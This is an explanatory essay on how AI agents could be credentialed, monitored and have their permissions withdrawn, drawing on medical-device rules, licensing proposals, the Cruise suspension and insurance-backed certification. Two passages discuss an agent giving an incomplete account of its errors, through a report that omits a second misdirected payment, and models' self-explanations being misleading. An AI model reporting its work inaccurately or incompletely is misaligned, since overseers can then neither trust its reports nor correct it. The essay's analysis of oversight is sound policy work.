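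*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the advance approval doesn't cover changes outside the plan, which need a new submission, and that the device must stay within its intended use. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission. Otherwise, a company could widen its own permission by rewriting the plan.

An issuer could use this approach for the bank's agent. A plan might let the bank adopt a new version of the same vendor's model if the new version makes at most five more errors than the old one on 1,000 saved cases and meets every floor. The bank would then double its review sample for two weeks and return to the old version if the alarm sounded. The issuer would approve these conditions once, and the bank would keep the results of each update for inspection.

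The comparison with medical devices is imperfect. A device manufacturer that trains its own model can describe the next change in some detail, but a bank usually buys its model from a vendor and may learn only that the new version is "better at reasoning." Because the bank couldn't describe an update in advance, its plan would have to specify the tests the update must pass. For the plan to work, the vendor would also have to keep the old version available long enough for the bank to compare the two and, if necessary, switch back.

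### Making a withdrawal take effect

Reducing an agent's permissions doesn't automatically stop work already under way. Suppose an agent gets approval for a $9,000 trade at 10:00 and queues it. At 10:01 the bank cuts the agent's limit to $1,000. If the queue checks only whether the trade was approved, the trade will still go through at 10:02.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that prevents this. The system keeps a record of the evidence behind an agent's permissions and the conditions in which that evidence applies. When a relevant condition changes, it recalculates what the agent may do, within a maximum that a person has set. It gives each set of permissions a number, called an epoch, and stamps that number on every approval. Just before an action takes effect, a checkpoint outside the agent's control compares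 the numbers:

epoch on the approval ≠ current epoch → reject

The agent can ask for approval again, but the system judges the request under the new limits.

Shajari built a prototype for a simulated trading agent. In one experiment, the agent had evidence of good performance in normal markets and could place live orders of up to $10,000. Shajari then moved the simulated market into conditions the tests had not covered, without changing the agent. The prototype cut the limit to $1,000 and removed permission to trade live. The agent could still propose practice trades, which needed a person's approval. When the market returned to normal, the prototype restored the earlier permissions under a new epoch.

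The old test results were still genuine, but they no longer applied. Shajari separates the question of whether results are genuine from whether they still apply, and credentials should be designed to do the same. A certificate can have a valid signature and be unexpired while the agent works in conditions that nobody tested.

Another test covered the queue problem. The agent received approval for an order under epoch 1, and a change in conditions then reduced its permissions and started epoch 2. When the agent tried to use the old approval, the checkpoint rejected it before the order reached the simulated broker. In a control test, Shajari changed only the colour theme of a dashboard. The permissions and the epoch stayed the same, and an earlier approval still worked.

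Someone has to choose how cautious the software's policy will be before the alarm sounds. Given the same loss of evidence, a conservative policy cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while a more tolerant policy allowed live orders of up to $5,000. A company under commercial pressure may choose a tolerant policy.

These results show that the mechanism can work in one simulated domain. Shajari wrote the software and the test scenarios, and supplied each change in conditions instead of making the system detect it. A change that no monitor detects would leave the old permissions in force. The tests also didn't measure how often the system would interrupt legitimate work. An attacker could cause such interruptions by feeding the system false signs of trouble until it shut the agent down.

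The simulated broker sat behind Shajari's checkpoint, but a real broker may accept an order a moment before the permissions change. Dealing with such an order requires the broker's cooperation or a system that can cancel it afterwards. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, for example if it has converted a customer's money into another currency but can't send it on. The bank needs to decide in advance which half-finished tasks the agent may complete and which a person must take over.

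Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unsolved problems in the field: enforcing permissions while agents are running, and limiting the combined effect of many small actions that are each permitted. Both problems affect withdrawing a credential. An agent limited to $1,000 per order can still place 50 orders before anyone reacts, unless the software also limits the total.

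### Narrowing, suspension and revocation

*Narrowing* removes part of an agent's scope. The bank might require approval for large payments again, lower a cap or withdraw one tool, while the rest of the credential stays in force. The automatic demotion that Weber and Taneja propose is a form of narrowing. Narrowing suits a problem traced to a known part of the agent's work, or an alarm that is still unexplained, because it reduces the risk without stopping all the work.

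*Suspension* temporarily stops the permitted work. It makes sense when the failure could be serious and the institution can't tell which parts of the scope are safe. The holder should know what it must show to get the credential back. Otherwise a suspension can drag on because nobody wants responsibility for ending it.

*Revocation* ends the credential. To regain it, the holder must apply again, not just report that it has fixed the fault. Revocation is appropriate when evidence has disproved the central claim about the agent, when the same failure returns after repairs, or when the holder has deliberately misled the issuer. In the last case, even good test results lose much of their value, because the issuer relied on the holder to supply them.

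These measures need different amounts of proof. A rising score on a CUSUM chart can justify narrowing an agent's scope for a week, since a mistaken decision does little harm and is easy to reverse. Revocation can destroy a vendor's business, so the issuer should first investigate and give the vendor a chance to reply. An issuer that waited for that much proof before taking any action would leave a failing agent at work.

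### The Cruise suspension

California's action against the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 shows what happens when a permit holder controls the evidence about its own failure. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* notes that a state agency other than the DMV had authorised Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco in August. On the evening of 2 October, a vehicle hit a pedestrian there and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car.

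According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching seven miles per hour before it stopped again.

Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the order, the video the officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency and asked for the full footage. It received the footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise on 24 October.

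The DMV's order gave two grounds. The first was that the vehicles were not safe for public operation, because the second movement suggested they might not respond properly when a pedestrian was hurt. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed this, and *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* paraphrases the company as saying it had shared the material "proactively and swiftly."

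The missing footage mattered because it contained the strongest evidence against the car. A driverless car that brakes but can't avoid someone thrown in front of it may have done as well as a human driver could. Dragging the person along the road was a separate failure that came from a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer, and officials who hadn't seen that part of the video couldn't judge it. Cruise's permit stayed in force for 22 days after the accident, including 11 after the DMV had the full video.

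An agent's record could leave out the worst part in a similar way. Suppose the bank's agent sends a payment to the wrong account, notices the error and tries to correct it with a second payment, which also goes astray. A report that ended with the agent noticing its mistake would be true but would omit the second payment. The issuer should therefore be able to get the complete log, up to the point where a person confirmed that the agent had stopped, directly from the system that stores it. Withholding that log should be a ground for suspension, whatever the log contains.

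California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing but left in force its permit for testing with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could therefore keep collecting evidence under supervision. The suspension had no set length, and to get the suspended permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the faults.

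The order took effect immediately. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV then had to provide within 21 days. Requesting a hearing would not lift the suspension in the meantime. This sequence protects the public first and gives the company a prompt chance to reply. An issuer of agent credentials could use the same sequence, regardless of who has the power to revoke them.

### When many people depend on the agent

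The DMV could stop Cruise without ending driverless taxi service in San Francisco, because the order did not apply to Waymo, which also operated there. Passengers could also take a bus or an ordinary taxi. Some agents will be much harder to replace. Suppose an AI system renews 10,000 prescriptions a week and its rate of harmful errors rises from 0.3 to 1 percent, adding 70 harmful renewals a week. If the available doctors can handle only 2,000 a week, stopping the system would leave 8,000 patients waiting, and some would run out of medicine.

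Narrowing may do less harm than either choice. If the riskiest 2,000 renewals account for 60 of the 100 errors, the doctors could handle those renewals and leave the rest to the system. About 40 harmful errors would remain each week, or fewer if extra checks caught some. That is still more than the 30 the system made before it declined, so the arrangement could be justified only while the system was being repaired.

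Sometimes the fault will be too serious for a partial measure. An agent that has begun sending patients' records to strangers has to stop, however many people are waiting. The institution then needs a fallback prepared in advance. It might keep the previous version of the agent ready to run, provided that version doesn't share the fault. It might also have an arrangement for urgent cases, like the emergency refills that Utah's pharmacists are already allowed to give.

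Shared systems make this problem larger. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model and the vendor finds a dangerous flaw, they may all have to stop using it on the same day, when none has staff to lend to another. Hsu and colleagues want platforms to keep a precise map of which agents depend on which components, so that a faulty tool voids only the Profiles that rely on it. But the map can't help much if the fault is in a model that every agent uses.

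An issuer is also likely to hesitate when a suspension would disrupt thousands of lives, and a company that knows this has less reason to fear one. Before people become that dependent on an agent, the issuer could limit its caseload to what its owner could cover by other means for, say, two weeks. The prescription service would then have to recruit more doctors or accept being much smaller, and either would remove some of the savings that made the agent attractive.

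## Should an AI agent be licensed like a practitioner or approved like a product?

American regulators approve medical products under one system and license the people who treat patients under another. An AI agent that renews prescriptions or diagnoses a rash resembles both a product and a practitioner. The choice of system affects who tests the agent, who can stop it and whom an injured patient can sue. The most detailed proposals come from medicine, and several of the groups behind them have money or professional territory at stake.

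### Approval as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some health software as a medical device, even when it runs on an ordinary computer. The manufacturer states an intended use, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions, and submits evidence for that use. AI tools often go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing device (Dattani, 2025, *From Software to Practitioner*). *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as "software as a medical device", mostly for narrow tasks.

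Product approval suits a lesion classifier because its use fits on a label, its behaviour stays the same until the manufacturer changes it, and one company is responsible for it. Bressman and colleagues argue that general-purpose models don't meet these conditions. Developers update such models often, but the FDA's process is designed to review a fixed algorithm once. The same model might interpret scans, set doses and counsel patients, so nobody can list every use in advance. One company may also train the model, another adapt it and a third supply plug-ins, which makes it unclear who is responsible.

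These criticisms are stronger for a general model than for an agent deployed to do one job. A company could ask the FDA to approve an agent that renews prescriptions for certain medicines, and the FDA wouldn't have to judge everything the underlying model can do. The FDA already has a way to approve planned changes in advance, which could cover some updates. Divided responsibility is a harder problem, but licensing wouldn't solve it either, because a regulator would still have to decide which of the three companies should hold the licence.

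A conversation can also drift away from the approved use. According to an FDA discussion paper described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), a conversational device may begin by informing a patient and end by directing them. For example, a patient might ask what a blood pressure reading means and, ten messages later, get advice to double a dose. The patient could follow that advice even if access controls prevented the agent from changing the prescription.

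### A residency for software

Bressman and colleagues propose licensing clinical AI roughly the way states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often treat patients under a doctor's supervision. Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Bressman is a senior fellow, summarises how each step of the licensing would work.

Suppose a developer wants hospitals to use its model for dosing antibiotics. The developer would apply for a licence that names the model's intended competencies. The model would first take technical tests of each competency, equivalent to a doctor's national board examinations. It would then do a "residency", a supervised pilot at a health system accredited for this purpose. The licence would specify which functions the model may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.

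Each hospital's AI governance committee would still decide whether to grant the model local privileges within the licence. It would then monitor the model's results and switch it off if they fell below a threshold. Every year, the developer would run an updated set of tests and report clinical results to a licensing board. The board could put the model on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public database would list disciplined models and the plans for correcting them.

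Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal digital licensing board, but also describe a version that relies on existing bodies. The FDA would keep its role in testing before release, so developers would not need to apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle continuing oversight and discipline, and a federal body would coordinate their standards.

In an editorial in the same issue, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and agree that licensing could be more flexible than device regulation. But they think existing rules are adequate for many single-purpose tools, and they expect that a central regulator will still have to check each general model for its particular dangers before release. They also question whether anyone could build boards with enough expertise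 in medical AI. State medical boards know how to investigate a doctor's conduct, but finding out why a model began to recommend the wrong dose requires different skills.

### Human exam scores and a federal office

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more centralised plan, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, in JAMA in April 2026. It concerns agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI that tools which help existing clinicians work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. Bergman argues that only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision would add enough capacity.

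Bergman's example is an AI system that provides primary care at a rural clinic with few or no doctors left. The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the national licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work at the clinic under supervision, with human clinicians reviewing its cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. After that, it could get a licence for a defined scope in that setting. The licence might allow it to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would need renewal every one or two years.

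Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services to run the scheme, funded by developers' fees. The Office would consult specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and medical training on the standards a system must meet. Its decisions about competence would bind the states, which would keep control of matters such as supervision and enforcement.

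The exam requirement is probably the weakest part of this plan. It is stricter than the rule for people, who only have to pass, but leading models already do very well on medical exams. The Oxford-led study found that chatbots' exam scores didn't predict how well the public would do when using them. Most of the useful evidence would therefore come from supervised work at the clinic, and its value would depend on how many patients the Office requires and how independently the clinicians judge each case.

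The plan's greatest strength is that it makes the setting part of the licence. Bergman told Penn LDI that the voluntary reviews of powerful models under a recent White House order examine the model, while the clinical risk depends on how it is deployed. Bergman also wants every health system to validate an AI tool on its own patients, citing the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool for a dangerous reaction to infection. The vendor's good results for that tool did not guarantee good results elsewhere.

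### A licence for the company

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures, would license companies as a new kind of healthcare provider, an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The Institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. It posted version 2.1 of the bill on 25 September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

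The licence a company needs depends on what its AI does and how urgent the patient's condition is. Under version 2.0, published in August, an AI that only suggests options for a chronic condition needs no licence. One that treats the condition under supervision needs a licence for supervised autonomy, and one that treats it alone needs a licence for full autonomy. The initial judgement of urgency is therefore very important, because an advisory tool that mistakes a heart attack for heartburn may handle an emergency as a case that needs no licence.

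A new company would normally start with a provisional licence for two years. During that time, the state could limit where the company operates, how many patients it has and which conditions it treats, and could require doctors to check a set number of cases. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If the state missed the deadline, a company that swore it met the requirements would automatically get a provisional licence. In version 2.0, that licence lasts up to another 90 days, or until the state decides. A service that saw 1,000 patients a day could therefore treat 90,000 people before any official had judged its evidence. The Cicero Institute wants the deadline because an agency could otherwise block a company by never answering.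 That concern is reasonable, especially where patients have no doctor, but a missed deadline is not evidence that the system is safe.

The Act also makes it hard to pass rules that restrict these companies. Any rule that materially limits what they may do, or creates a new material barrier to entering the market, needs the approval of two-thirds of an advisory board. In version 2.0, the governor appoints nine board members: four licensed healthcare providers, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as AI, health technology and patient safety. Approval takes six votes, so the four experts could block a restriction that all five other members supported. The official who proposes the rule must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. That official could still suspend a company without the board's approval.

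One exception weakens the limits on new services. Even if the state has capped a company's patient numbers, version 2.0 lets the company treat consenting patients who have a physician's referral or attestation that they meet one of six criteria, such as having several chronic conditions or a life-threatening one. These patients may have the most to gain from better access, but they are more likely to suffer serious harm from a mistake.

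Nonalgorithmic points out that the Act promises to protect public health instead of the economic interests of healthcare professions, but several of its provisions serve those of AI companies. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI*, a pitch for an earlier version, says it would give investors enough certainty to "deploy significant capital". This motive is a reason to look closely at who must provide evidence under the Act, though it doesn't prove that the Act is unsafe. Companies need evidence to get a full licence, but so does the state if it wants to restrict them.

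### The bills so far

Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the Act in 2026, but neither bill passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. The idea may return in 2027. The *Clinical AI Services Act* presents the same proposal as a draft policy for the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills with state legislators.

The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI systems prescribe medicines without human sign-off. It combines licensing with product approval, because a system would need both a state's authorisation to prescribe and the FDA's approval or clearance. Congress was still considering the bill when Bressman and colleagues wrote about it in November 2025. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

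States can also allow AI to do clinical work without creating a licence, as Utah did for prescription renewals. Bressman told Penn LDI that states building regulatory sandboxes like Utah's should try to agree on standards. Bressman added that states experimenting with licensing AI should set clear standards themselves instead of letting developers set the terms.

### Still a product?

Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, objects to treating agents as if they were clinicians. In a JAMA Health Forum article of September 2026, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, Sharfstein argues that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people's health in a day than any licensed clinician. Sharfstein therefore wants independent checks of companies' claims and careful control over the conditions in which people use an agent.

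Sharfstein gives the example of an agent that adjusts blood pressure medicine. A patient may have good reason to trust it if their own doctor recommended it, but the same software may be riskier if anyone can use it without a doctor. A counselling agent might likewise help someone who uses it in moderation but harm someone who talks to it for more than 12 hours a day.

California's legislature took a similar approach in SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy that was awaiting the governor's decision in late September. An AI could score a standard mental health questionnaire, but a licensed professional would have to decide what the score meant. With the FDA's authorisation, an AI could talk to patients on its own but could not make decisions about therapy. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that this would create a "clinician bottleneck". That is the intended effect, but sending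 every decision to a therapist cannot fix the shortage in a region that has too few of them.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the US, has taken a position between licensing and product approval. Its October 2026 framework for agents in healthcare starts from the principle that an agent must earn clinical authority with evidence and keep it by performing well. The framework covers which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). It uses the word "licensure", but according to Nonalgorithmic, a footnote defines this as authorisation to operate in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

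A state medical licence can be broad because years of training and professional norms discourage doctors from working outside their specialty. An agent has no such training in when to decline a job, so its permission has to list the work it may do, as a hospital's clinical privileges do for a surgeon. The AMA's approach therefore resembles a credential for a deployment more closely than a medical licence or a general approval of a model would.

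The AMA has its own interests to protect, because autonomous agents could compete with its members. In June 2026 it adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. A resolution before the AMA (2026) called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In November the AMA announced a policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". An agent could still be authorised for one function without being called a physician. The June policies are harder to reconcile with a framework for agents that take on clinical functions, unless a physician makes the final decision in every case.

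### Where the comparison with a doctor breaks down

A doctor who could lose a licence, an income and a reputation has a reason to be careful before anyone gets hurt. Suspending an AI model stops it from doing harm, but the threat of suspension works only if it influences the people who build and run the model. The "probation" that Bressman and colleagues propose is therefore useful mainly as an order to repair or restrict the software. The Cicero Institute's plan is better in this respect because it licenses a company, which can lose revenue. Version 2.0 also requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10 percent of the company. But the owners may decide that a fine is worth paying, and the model bill leaves the size of the fine blank.

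An AI system can also change much faster than a doctor, so the periodic checks in both JAMA-family proposals offer little protection on their own. Bressman and colleagues criticise device regulation for relying on a single review, yet a model tested in January under their annual scheme could be substantially different by February. Their plan and Bergman's would both need rules that suspend permission after a material update. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes is therefore worth keeping from the product model.

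The number of patients matters even more. Suppose a doctor treats 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, and has a mistaken belief that causes harm in one case in 10,000. The doctor would harm about one patient every two years. An AI system with the same fault and 100,000 patients a day would harm about ten people a day, or 3,650 in a year if nobody recorded the outcomes. If someone did record them, people could discover the AI's fault within days, whereas they might never discover the doctor's.

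A second opinion often helps because doctors in different hospitals make different mistakes, but copies of a model tend to share the same ones. Licensing a model is therefore more like licensing a whole profession than admitting one new member. Bergman's plan limits this risk by tying each licence to a setting, and Bressman's does so by letting hospitals grant or refuse local privileges. The Cicero Institute's plan allows caps on patient numbers, but its exception for patients in greater need weakens them. It also lets a company with a full licence in one state get one in another without a new provisional period, unless the second state finds that the first state's patient protections are materially weaker or that the company wants a wider scope.

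Copying also has advantages. A surgeon who moves to another hospital may not work as well with a new team, but each copy of an AI system starts with the same model. A central body could therefore test the system's general abilities once, and each hospital could concentrate on testing it with its own patients, records and staff. Bressman's and Bergman's proposals both include this division of work, which is the part of medical licensing that transfers best to AI.

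AI systems are also much easier to test than doctors. An ordinary test can give an AI system the same case 1,000 times, with small changes each time and no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a doctor. Human exams have few questions because candidates have limited time, and examiners assume that someone who answers well has the other abilities that usually accompany that knowledge. That assumption is unsafe for a model. An issuer that relied mainly on exam scores would keep the weakness of a human exam when it could run a far more demanding test.

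Software can also keep a complete record of its work. The Cicero Institute's Act requires companies to save every version of their AI for two years, so that investigators can replay the logic used with a particular patient. But version 2.0 of the Act exempts components that the company can't access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. A company that rents its model from a vendor could save its own instructions and settings but not the model that made the decision, so investigators might be unable to reproduce that decision after an accident. A state could prevent this by licensing a service only if the model's vendor agreed to preserve each version or give investigators access to it.

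A patient can question a doctor about a decision and judge the answer. An AI system can also explain its decisions, but Anthropic's investigation of its models' break-ins showed that these explanations can be misleading. The fuller record of an AI system's work is useful only if investigators compare the system's stated reasons with what it did when they changed the evidence.

### Authorising the firm

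A regulator can also authorise a firm and hold its professionals responsible for the software it uses. The main example is Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced in May 2025 that it had authorised the firm. Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, which handles most claims of up to £10,000.

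The regulator did not license the AI as a solicitor. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry professional indemnity insurance. The regulator also asked how the firm would check the system's work, protect client confidentiality and avoid conflicts of interest. The AI needs the client's approval before each step, and it can't propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases.

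Authorising a firm, rather than its AI, uses sanctions that already work on people. A solicitor who could be barred from practice has a strong reason to stop a faulty system, and enough authority in the firm to do it. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether software can be a legal professional. But a firm's authorisation is poor evidence about a particular version of its AI. A well-run firm could adopt a worse model by mistake, so it would still need evidence for each deployment.

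Debt recovery is also an easier place to start than medicine. A wrong letter about an unpaid invoice can do damage, but the firm can often correct it, and a judge decides the cases that go to trial. In medicine, a patient may take the wrong drug before anyone notices the mistake. A medical version would need tighter limits on what the AI may do alone, and professionals with enough time to supervise it.

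The Cicero Institute's Act is close to this approach, although it calls the company a provider. Many American states restrict companies from practising medicine, and the Act would waive those restrictions for licensed AI services. The main difference is that the responsible professional would have less at stake than the solicitors at Garfield.Law. Each company with a licence for supervised or full autonomy must name a physician as medical director, but that role doesn't automatically make the physician liable for the AI's decisions. Nonalgorithmic describes the physician as shielded, though the Act's wording seems to allow a claim that the director was personally negligent, for example by approving an unsafe procedure for emergencies.

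### Who would be liable?

Suppose an AI agent renews a medicine for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail. A laboratory result showing the kidney problem was in the hospital's records, but the hospital had not given the agent access to them. A doctor approved the renewal after reading only the agent's summary. The proposals differ on who would be responsible.

| Approach | Who would answer for the harm |
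|---|---|
| Approved product | The manufacturer for a defective product; the hospital and doctor for their own negligence |
| Bressman and colleagues' licence | The doctor and hospital, because a doctor supervised the decision |
| Cicero Institute's licence | The licensed company, with possible claims against others who were negligent |
| The AMA's shared liability | Mainly the hospital, which controlled the connection to its records |
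| Authorised firm | The firm and the professionals accountable for its work |

Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, liability depends on the agent's autonomy. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted licences and higher-risk functions, while the developer would be liable for lower-risk functions in which the agent has more autonomy. Dattani reports that this clarity could help create a market for AI insurance. But a clear rule can still make the wrong party liable. The developer would be liable if the agent worked alone, even though the hospital had failed to connect the records, and a supervising doctor could be liable without having had a realistic chance to spot the error.

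The AMA's liability brief of 29 October tries to avoid this by basing liability on each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can "meaningfully exercise". In this example, the doctor's share would depend on whether the agent's summary showed that the kidney result was missing. The developer might also be partly liable if the agent should have refused to continue without the result.

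This is the fairest rule for the people involved, but it may be slow for the patient, who might have to sue three parties while each blames the others. A legislature could make one party, such as the hospital, pay the patient first and then let it recover money from whoever else was at fault. The AMA has an interest in the outcome, since it has asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

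Its view conflicts with one account of the Federation of State Medical Boards' position. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the AMA, told Law360 that the Federation's principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI poorly. Sole liability would give doctors a strong reason to check an agent's work or avoid using the agent. It would not settle who is liable when an agent treats a patient without a doctor.

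The Cicero Institute's Act gives patients a clearer defendant in that situation. When a patient reasonably relies on a licensed service for a decision about care, the company owes the patient the same kind of duty a human provider would. The patient could compare the AI's conduct with what a prudent clinician would have done, without proving that the software had a defect. In exchange, companies that substantially comply with the rules during the trial period would get a cap on damages for harms such as pain and suffering. The cap wouldn't apply to gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate misconduct, or to economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages.

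Even when it is clear who is liable, the defendant needs enough money to pay. Version 2.0 gives an example of insurance that covers $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. That total is $1,500 per patient for a doctor with 2,000 patients, but $6 per patient for an AI service with 500,000. If a fault harmed one patient in 1,000, the doctor would face two claims and the company would face 500, leaving the company's insurance with $6,000 for each injured person. The Act directs companies to take the number of patients into account, but it doesn't specify how much more cover they would need.

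## Who could grant and revoke credentials independently?

Whatever legal form an agent's permission takes, many of the parties that could grant it would benefit from doing so. A vendor wants to sell its agent, and an assessor hired by the vendor wants to be hired again.

Six designs divide the work differently, and two come from new organisations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a startup that certifies agents under its own standard, AIUC-1, and sells insurance for them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers.

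| Design | Who issues | Who tests | Who pays | Who can revoke | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | A third party, public or private | The issuer | Not specified | Not specified, but changes to the agent can void it | Proposal |
| Agent Reliability Profile, highest level | The institution that runs the agent | An independent assessor | Not settled | Not settled, but listed changes void it | Working draft |
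| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC, alongside an outside auditor | The company seeking the certificate | AIUC, as issuer | In use |
| AVERI's audits | Nobody, since an audit is a finding and not a permit | Outside auditors | Not settled | Nobody | Proposal |
| Regulatory market | Private regulators with a government licence | The private regulators | The companies they regulate | The private regulator, which can lose its own licence | Proposal |
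| California's SB 813 | Nobody, since the state only designates verifiers | Designated verifiers | The company, at market rates | The state, but only a verifier's designation | In force from January 2027 |

### Arguing for a level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue autonomy certificates for agents. A developer would submit a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would go into the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

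Suppose a developer wants a level 3 certificate for a purchasing agent that has to consult its user about preferences. The autonomy case might include logs of 500 purchases in which the agent asked before choosing. The issuer could then have the user stop answering and check whether the agent waits or buys something anyway.

Private tests make it harder to train an agent just to pass. But a developer whose agent fails can submit a revised version, and the proposal sets no limit on attempts. Repeated attempts would let some bad agents through by luck, as in the calculation for Legion's first phase. Each rejection would also reveal something about the tests, so the issuer would need fresh ones each time.

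Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. They explain how a developer would renew a certificate after changing the agent, but not how an issuer would revoke the certificate of an unchanged agent that misbehaved.

### The Profile's three levels

Hsu and colleagues have the institution that runs the agent keep its Agent Reliability Profile, but who checks the Profile depends on its level. At Level 1, "asserted", software compiles the Profile from the institution's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it, but nobody tests the agent. At Level 2, "validated", the institution tests the agent in its own environment and keeps records that would let others repeat the tests. At Level 3, "verified", a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report.

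The autonomy tier, domain, actions and controls can each have a different level. The headline level is the lowest of the four:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside firm has verified a payment agent's domain, actions and controls, but the bank has only asserted that clerks approve every payment. The first three are at Level 3 and the last is at Level 1, so the headline is the lowest, Level 1. An average of 2.5 would hide that nobody had checked whether the clerks read what they approve. An outsider can't check this without the bank's help, because the evidence is in the bank's approval logs.

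At Level 3, an independent assessor runs the same tests. If those tests include no forged invoices, the assessor will miss the same weakness that the bank missed. Hsu and colleagues also propose a separate benchmark with hidden, changing scenarios. It would allow comparisons between institutions but add no assurance about how an agent behaves in a particular bank.

The draft doesn't specify what qualifications the assessor needs, whether the assessor must work on site, or whether a registry would re-check a sample of Profiles. American banks can't yet get the answers from their supervisors, because the new guidance on managing model risk that the federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

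### A certificate tied to insurance

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, Fortune (2025) reported. Its certificate covers particular agents, so it is closer to a credential than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is. Outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, according to the company's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board in July 2026.

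Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February. It says the tests take place every quarter and use thousands of adversarial scenarios (Schellman, 2026). BSI offers the same kind of audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors must review an agent's production code, configuration and logs.

The process also gives AIUC conflicting jobs. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written by a manager at Schellman, AIUC looks for gaps in a company's safeguards, helps the company close them, and then tests the result. This usually takes four to eight weeks. An adviser who has spent a month helping a client prepare may find it hard to fail that client. For this reason, American law bars auditors of public companies from selling them many kinds of consulting.

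In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

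AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent failed. Most auditors have no such incentive, but capping the policy's payout weakens AIUC's. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC charges $100,000 a year for a policy that pays up to $5 million, and the agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. The expected payout is $50,000 a year, so the policy is profitable even though the expected harm is $500,000. The insurer also pays nothing for harm that nobody traces to the agent.

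It is also unclear how much of the loss would fall on AIUC. In an announcement by ElevenLabs, the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, AIUC's chief executive says that "leading insurers" are offering the cover. This suggests that other companies carry at least part of the risk.

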